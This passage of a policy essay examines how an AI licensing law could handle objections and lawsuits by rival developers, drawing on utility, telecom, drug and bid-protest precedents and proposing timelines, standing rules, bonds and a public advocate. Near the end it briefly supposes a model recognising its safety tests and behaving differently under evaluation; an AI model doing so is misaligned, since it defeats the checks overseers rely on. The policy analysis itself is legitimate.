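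Avangrid offered to pay for the work, but NextEra also wanted compensation for the revenue it might lose if the work kept the plant closed longer. NextEra argued that a nuclear plant had to put safety first and that nobody could make the company upgrade its equipment to help a competitor. In October 2020 both companies took the dispute to the federal energy regulator.

In February 2023 the regulator ruled that NextEra's agreement to connect to the grid already obliged it to keep the breaker adequate, and ordered it to replace the breaker without payment for lost profits. The D.C. Circuit upheld the order in 2024. The ruling took 28 months, but the delay mattered less than it might have because the referendum happened to stop construction for much of that time.

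Limiting petitions would not have solved this problem, because NextEra could wait without filing anything. The regulator could enforce an obligation in NextEra's connection agreement, and without that obligation Avangrid might have had to pay whatever NextEra asked. Some frontier AI developers depend on competitors in a similar way, because they rent computing power from companies that build competing models.

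### Talen and Amazon

In 2024 two large utility groups objected to a data centre deal and got the regulator to block part of it. Talen Energy, the main owner of the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, had sold Amazon a data centre campus next to the plant for $650 million. Amazon would take electricity directly from the reactors, eventually up to 960 megawatts. Because this power would not cross the public grid, it would mostly avoid the charges that fund the grid.

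The plant's connection agreement allowed 300 megawatts of this direct supply. The regional grid operator, PJM, asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to approve an increase to 480. The utility groups Exelon and American Electric Power protested that other customers might have to pay up to $140 million more a year, because the data centre would still rely on the grid without paying its share. Talen disputed the figure. The protesters also had a financial interest, since utilities earn money from building and running power lines, and a data centre connected directly to a power plant needs fewer of them.

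On November 1, 2024, the commission rejected the increase by two votes to one, because PJM had not shown that the plant needed terms so different from the standard agreement. The chairman, Willie Phillips, dissented, warning that the decision would set back grid reliability and national security, since the country needed data centres for AI. In April 2025, the commission refused to reconsider.

The protest did not keep Amazon out for long. In June 2025 Amazon and Talen announced a contract worth about $18 billion for up to 1,920 megawatts, twice the original maximum. The electricity will now travel over the grid, so Amazon will pay for grid service. Meanwhile the commission had opened an inquiry into how PJM treated data centres next to power plants, and in December 2025 it ordered PJM to write new rules that let these data centres choose among several kinds of grid service.

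This is probably the best result any objector got in these disputes, judged by what it did for the public. The utilities were protecting their own business, but they raised a real question about who should pay for the grid, and the commission could answer it for every data centre in the region instead of only for Amazon's. It also helped that the objection was about money. If a data centre pays too little, the regulator can change the price later, but it can't undo the help a model has already given someone to build a weapon.

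### Where the contest went

Of the curbs in this record, the FCC's cap on payments worked most cleanly, because an objector has to return to the FCC to withdraw and the payment leaves a record. The cap does not deter a company that wants the delay itself, as the generators in Maine did because they stood to gain from it. A cap would have made no difference in that dispute, since nobody was offering to end NextEra's opposition in exchange for payment.

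The dispute in Maine continued after each court ruling. When NextEra lost its appeal, the opponents turned to a referendum, and when the court struck that down, they wrote a broader one. Each step moved the decision further from people whose job was to study power lines. The 2023 spending ban then targeted a company on the other side of the dispute, and the courts blocked that too.

Limits on what a company may argue to a regulator about a rival's licence could have the same effect in AI. A developer that could not object to the licence might instead pay for advertisements about the rival's model or support a state ballot measure, and nobody running those campaigns would have to answer the rival's evidence. In the FCC and Talen disputes, the companies at least had to submit their arguments in writing, under their own names, to an agency whose engineers could check them.

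## How an AI licensing law could handle suits by rivals

Congress could send rivals' objections to an expert agency and limit what those rivals gain from delay. Older laws contain examples of almost every rule Congress would need, but some would work badly for frontier AI because it differs from the industries those laws cover.

### Four companies, secret tests and models nobody can recall

The FCC licenses thousands of radio stations, but an AI agency would have very few applicants. An early draft from the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). If each applied for two licences a year, the agency would decide eight applications, and every objector would soon be an applicant itself. Such a small group could sue over everything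 or settle into a truce in which nobody objects. Some companies also have financial reasons to spare each other, as Google does after investing billions of dollars in Anthropic. But a company could also gain a lot by delaying a rival. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so holding up one model for three months could change which company leads.

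Much of the evidence in a rival's suit would be secret. In June 2026 President Trump set up a voluntary review of new models that includes classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). If a licence depended on those benchmarks, a rival would not know the questions or the score. Some of this secrecy is justified, because publishing the prompts that got weapons advice out of a model would help people build weapons, and rivals would learn from a developer's full application how it trains its safeguards.

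A late ruling can't recover a model that customers have already downloaded. Cancelling the licence then wins back few of those customers, so the rival has little reason to pay for the rest of the case.

The government has already restricted a model without any licensing law. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls this a de facto licensing regime that gave the company no due process. Rivals had no rights in it either, because the export control law exempts such decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act. Even under a new licensing law, an agency could use powers like these to avoid inconvenient procedures unless Congress barred it from doing so. The FRONTIER Act would partly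 do this by allowing federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency orders, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

### Who may sue

Government contracting has a working system for fast challenges between competitors. A company that loses a bid for a federal contract can file a "bid protest" with the agency that awarded it or with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Seyfarth's *Federal Bid Protests* explains that agencies hear protests from actual or prospective bidders whose direct economic interests the award would affect. GAO defines who can protest in much the same way.

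An AI law could similarly admit only companies that hold, or have applied for, a licence for a comparable model. That would settle the question on which Envirocare lost, because Congress would have named competitors as challengers, and it would keep out associations formed to bring a single suit. But it would also exclude a hospital or a software company whose systems the model might attack, and the only challengers would be three companies competing for the applicant's customers.

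People who expect rivals to strengthen safety review would probably let "any person adversely affected" by a licence sue. Those who worry most about delay would let only the applicant sue, much as the FRONTIER Act gives only the developer a hearing on an emergency order. Those who mainly fear that companies will hold each other back could bar competitors from suing but still allow suits by anyone else with an injury.

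Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would avoid rivals' suits over licences by not creating any. The Commerce Department would instead have to persuade a federal court to block a dangerous model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). If the department never went to court, rivals could not force it to.

### Which arguments a rival may use

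Congress has limited competitors' objections to questions of fitness before. When it abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it told the Department of Transportation to hear a complaint about a trucking company's registration only if the complaint is that the company does not or will not meet the requirements, which include safety rules and insurance. An established trucking company can no longer object that a new one will take its business.

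The same limit in an AI law would rule out cases like Catalyst's suit over exclusivity. It would be less effective against weak safety arguments, since a good lawyer can present almost anything as a safety issue, as Vanda did with braille.

Congress could also bar courts from overturning a licence over a mistake that didn't affect the agency's decision. Under the Clean Air Act, a court can overturn a rule for a procedural error only if there is a substantial likelihood that the agency would otherwise have written a significantly different rule. Under this test, an AI licence would survive if the agency had forgotten to attach an appendix. It might also survive if the agency had forgotten to run a test for biological weapons risks, because the rival would have to prove that the test would have gone badly. A fairer version would let the rival win if the missing test could reasonably have changed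 the outcome.

A rule that limits rivals to safety arguments also has to cover the claim that the agency let a model skip review. Without an explicit clause, a judge might treat that claim as a dispute about definitions rather than safety and refuse to hear it.

### Objecting to the agency first

Under the Natural Gas Act, a court may not consider an objection that the challenger left out of its request for an agency rehearing, unless it had a reasonable excuse. A similar rule for AI would let the agency's engineers hear about a flaw while they could still act on it, and would stop a rival from holding back its best argument for court.

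The rival could still wait until the last day for comments. GAO's rules address this by requiring a company to protest within ten days of when it knew, or should have known, of the problem. A drug company that files a 505(q) petition has to swear to the date it learned the facts. An AI law could combine the ten-day deadline with the sworn date, so that a developer that found a flaw in a competitor's safeguards on March 1 would have to report it by March 11 or lose the right to sue over it.

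A developer that reports a safety problem late should lose only its right to sue. If the agency ignored late reports, a developer that had missed the deadline would have no reason to send one. The agency could instead accept the information at any time and reopen the licence on its own initiative.

Rivals also need enough information to object, so the agency would have to publish a summary of each application soon after receiving it, listing the tests the developer had run and the safeguards it was relying on.

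### How long the case may take

David Sacks has warned that an AI approval agency would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" (Fortune, 2026). Lawsuits could lengthen these queues, so anyone who shares his worry will want deadlines for judges as well as for the agency.

GAO is much faster than the courts. Under the U.S. Code's *Review of protests; effect on contracts pending decision*, it must notify the agency of a protest within one day, and the agency has 30 days to send GAO a complete report with all the relevant documents. GAO must rule within 100 days of receiving the protest. It meets this deadline partly by working almost entirely on paper. Crowell & Moring's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* (2025) records hearings in only three cases in fiscal 2025.

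GAO issues recommendations, not orders, but under 31 USC 3554 it must tell Congress when an agency does not fully follow one. Congress could create a similar board for AI licences, with its own technical staff, and allow appeals to a court. The board would be quicker than a court and probably better at reading test results, but an appeal would add another stage.

Congress can also give courts a deadline. In 1976, to speed up a pipeline for Alaskan natural gas, it gave opponents 60 days to sue and told the court to rule within 90 days unless the Constitution required longer. The 2024 law that forced the sale of TikTok's American business set no deadline for the judges, but they knew the ban would begin in January 2025. The D.C. Circuit took seven months to decide the company's challenge, and the Supreme Court took another 32 days. Both courts were working about as fast as they could on a case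 of national importance.

### Whether a challenge suspends the licence

The Natural Gas Act leaves an approval in force during an appeal unless the agency or the court suspends it. In bid protests, by contrast, if a company protests soon enough after the award, the winner normally has to stop work until the Government Accountability Office (GAO) decides. In 2009 the U.S. Court of Federal Claims held that the Transportation Security Administration had to halt a contract until GAO resolved the protest or the agency sought to override the halt.

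Under the U.S. Code, the agency can override the suspension if the senior official responsible personally finds, in writing, that going ahead is in the best interests of the United States or that urgent and compelling circumstances do not permit waiting. The agency must also send GAO an explanation, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Withholding of award and suspension of contract performance*.

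An automatic halt would suit people who worry most about an unsafe release, especially of a downloadable model, but it would also help a company that wanted to hold a rival back. In the earlier invented example, a developer protected $50 million for each month that its competitor was off the market. A $5 million lawsuit that triggered a 100-day automatic halt would protect about $164 million, even if the suit was certain to fail. Most losing bidders for government contracts gain much less from a halt because they aren't selling to the government in the meantime, whereas an AI challenger would nearly always be selling to the customers who were waiting.

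The override would not fix this, because an administration that saw AI as a race with China could declare every release urgent, and one that disliked a particular developer could refuse to declare that developer's releases urgent.

The law could also make every model wait a fixed period before release and require any challenge to be decided within that period. Filing an objection would then add no delay, so a rival would gain nothing unless it won.

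### Who sees the evidence

Under the U.S. Code, an agency facing a bid protest must share with the protester any relevant document that would not give it a competitive advantage, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) can issue protective orders for the rest. The protester's outside lawyers can then read the winner's confidential proposal but cannot show it to their client. GAO refuses access to lawyers who help make the client's business decisions.

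This would work less well for AI, because the lawyers would need an engineer to tell them whether a test was any good, and many of the best engineers work for the companies involved. An engineer who had spent two weeks reading how a competitor built its safeguards would still remember it after returning to work. A protective order could bar the expert from working for any frontier developer for a year, but then few good engineers would volunteer.

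The judge could appoint an expert instead. Federal trial judges already have this power but seldom use it. When they review an agency's decision, they normally consider only the agency's file, so Congress would have to say that an expert could help the judge understand that file. The expert could answer a narrow question, such as whether the testers had tried the strongest attacks known at the time. The rival would lose some control over its case, which people who distrust rivals' motives would see as an advantage.

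Classified evidence needs stricter rules. When the State Department designates a foreign terrorist organisation, the government can show the judges classified material that the organisation never sees. A rival developer in that position would have to argue against a test it could not read. The court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance has a better system. Since 2015 it has had to keep a list of at least five outside specialists, eligible for security clearances, whom it can ask to argue against the government or explain the technology. An AI law could create a similar list.

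### Cancelling the licence or repairing it

Agencies often correct their own mistakes after a complaint. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 33 Protests, Disputes, and Appeals* lets the head of an agency take any step that GAO could have recommended. In fiscal 2025, GAO upheld 53 of the 380 protests it decided on the merits, or 14%. But by Crowell & Moring's figures, protesters got some relief in 52% of cases, mostly because agencies acted before GAO ruled. Washington Technology's *Bid protest system working as intended, GAO data shows* (2025) takes this as a sign that most protesters have legitimate concerns. Some agencies probably gave in to get their contracts moving, so the share of protests that exposed real mistakes is likely to be below 52%.

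An AI agency should have the same power to reopen a licence when it receives an objection. That would please people who want better reviews and people who want fewer court cases.

If the case does reach a ruling and the court leaves the licence in force while the agency repairs its decision, the repair can take years. In December 2008 the D.C. Circuit left an unlawful air pollution rule in place while the Environmental Protection Agency replaced it, and the replacement took effect in January 2015. An AI law could end the licence, say, 45 days after the ruling unless the agency had repaired its decision by then.

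The law could also stop a company from protecting its licence by signing up customers quickly during the case. If an agency overrides a halt because going ahead is in the country's best interests, GAO must ignore the cost and disruption of ending the contract when it decides what to recommend. The law could likewise require judges reviewing an AI licence to ignore the cost and disruption of cancelling it. Customers would then know that they might lose access to a disputed model, and some would wait to sign up.

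### Costs, good faith and payments

Making the loser pay would hardly deter companies of this size. The hypothetical developer expected to gain $55 million after paying its own lawyers. If it also had to pay $10 million of other parties' costs whenever it won neither a stay nor a cancellation, which happened about 86% of the time, it would still expect to gain about $46 million. In 2017 Congress ordered a similar pilot scheme, in which large defence contractors would pay the government's costs for protests they lost, but it repealed the scheme at the start of 2021.

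A bond would have more effect. When a federal trial judge grants an early injunction, the plaintiff normally has to post security to compensate the other side if the injunction turns out to be wrong. An AI law could require a bond large enough to cover the rival's lost profit. Even then, a plaintiff that has the market to itself could gain from delay. In the earlier example, each month of delay protected $60 million for the established developer and cost the newcomer $30 million, so the established developer would still be $30 million a month ahead after losing the full bond. A bond that size would also stop a small company or a non-profit from asking for a halt, so the court would need the power to waive it.

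The law could copy the sworn statement that drug companies make with a 505(q) petition. Signing the statement is weak evidence of good faith, but the company can be punished if its internal documents later contradict it.

The law could also copy the FCC's limit on payments for withdrawing an objection. AI companies could disguise such a payment in many ways, because they buy computing power from one another, license technology and invest in each other's businesses. The law could therefore require a developer that dropped an objection to give the agency every contract it signed with the licence holder over the following year.

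### A challenge inside a 90-day wait

The White House originally proposed a 90-day government review before release. The voluntary version that Trump signed shortened this to 30 days, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) explains that Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay a company's own AI research, not its sales.

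Suppose Congress required 90 days before release and wanted the whole challenge to fit inside them. The timetable might look like this:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer files its application and a copy of the model that it may not change. The agency publishes a summary. |
| 5 | Rivals' cleared lawyers and experts get the sealed file. |
| 25 | Rivals file their objections. |
| 35 | The developer replies. |
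| 50 | The agency decides and answers each objection in writing. |
| 55 | Time to sue runs out. The agency sends the court the sealed record. |
| 70 | Both sides finish their written arguments. |
| 75 | The court holds a closed hearing. |
| 90 | The court rules, and the developer can release the model if the licence survives. |

The lawyers and experts would need security clearances before the application arrived, since getting one can take months. The court would have 35 days to rule after receiving the record. The Supreme Court decided the TikTok case in about that time, but lower-court judges had already worked on it for seven months.

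The tests are a bigger problem. Suppose a rival objects on day 25 that the developer's testers gave up too easily. The agency reads the developer's reply on day 35, agrees with the rival and repeats the tests, which takes three weeks. The results arrive on day 56, six days after the agency should have decided. If the model fails, the developer might need two weeks to improve the safeguards, and the agency would need another three weeks to test the improved model, finishing on day 91. The wait would be over before the agency had decided or the court had started.

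If the agency started the repeat tests on day 25, without waiting for the reply, it would save ten days and finish the second round on day 81. That would leave nine days for a decision and a court case, so the agency would be under heavy pressure to reject the objection and defend the original tests as good enough, which is the outcome a challenge is supposed to prevent.

Some disputes could start before a developer applies for a licence. According to Parekh, Amodei wants developers to assess a frontier model's risks when they begin training it or using it internally, so the agency could decide well in advance which tests it expected. Rivals that thought a standard test was too weak could challenge it once for all developers, as DISH should have done with the FCC's interference method. That would leave the 90 days for disputes about a particular model, although a surprising test result could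 still disrupt the timetable.

The law would also have to specify what happens on day 91 if the court hasn't ruled. A developer that can go ahead with its release has a reason to delay the case, while one that has to wait loses time to its rival. The rule could depend on whether the release is reversible. A developer could then sell access to a model on its own servers before the ruling, but could not publish the weights until afterwards. This would restrict companies that give their models away the most, and those may be the competitors that others most want to slow down.

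### Who could do the job instead of rivals

A public advocate inside the agency would see the whole file and have no sales at stake. The Postal Regulatory Commission, which oversees the US Postal Service, must already name an officer to represent the general public in its public proceedings. An AI advocate could argue against each licence, like the investigator in Dewatripont and Tirole's model whose only task is to find reasons to refuse.

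However, the advocate might do nothing, like the coal consumers' official who left the New York businesses to sue by themselves. Contracting law has a partial remedy. In competitions over whether federal employees or a private company should do some government work, one agency official can protest on the employees' behalf. Under the U.S. Code, if a majority of the employees ask for a protest, the official must file one unless there is no reasonable basis for it, and must tell Congress about any refusal. An AI law could give the engineers who tested a model the same power over the advocate. Engineers who suspected that a model had recognised its tests could then press the advocate to act, as well as writing a memo.

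The advocate would also need a budget and an express right to go to court. Judges might doubt that one part of the executive branch can sue another, and a president with the power to fire the advocate could end the case.

Independent auditors would have better access than any rival. Under the FRONTIER Act, they could see unredacted records at any time and would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce. But their incentives are a problem, because in Illinois the developer will choose and pay its auditor, and Bullock expects auditors to compete by causing their customers the least trouble. Bullock thinks federal licensing of auditors could prevent this, because officials could set minimum standards and revoke a lenient auditor's licence.

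Anthropic's proposals have differed on how independent evaluators must be. Its June framework would have required evaluators with no financial ties to the developer and proposed a system for rating and assigning them, so that companies could not choose a lenient one, according to The Decoder. The draft bill that leaked in October would let a developer pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result, Stanciuc reports, and critics said that evaluators could certify themselves. Even a good auditor only reports its findings, so if the agency ignored a warning, somebody else would have to take the agency to court.

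Non-profit groups would be willing to do that, but they would have to find a member with a real injury. Congress could remove that obstacle for suits against developers that lied in their applications. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep part of the money, and the Supreme Court held in 2000 that this share is enough for standing. A similar clause could cover licence applications, but it wouldn't help against an agency that had carelessly approved an honest one. Courts might also strike it down, because a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that Congress cannot hand this kind of law enforcement to private people.

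State attorneys general have lawyers, public duties and less trouble with standing, though a state generally has to show harm to itself, such as the cost of repairing its own computers after an attack. The FRONTIER Act would let attorneys general who opted in receive audit reports and sue developers for penalties of up to $1 million a day, but would give them no part in emergency orders. A right to challenge licences would create as many as 50 more possible plaintiffs, many of them elected politicians. Rivals could lobby them, as NextEra lobbied the voters of Maine.

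Congress could also let rivals supply evidence without letting them control the lawsuit. A rival would send its evidence to the public advocate, who would have to answer in writing within a few days and would alone decide whether to go to court. The rival could not time the case, prolong it or drop it in return for payment. It would also have less reason to spend money looking for flaws, since it could not be sure the advocate would act on them.
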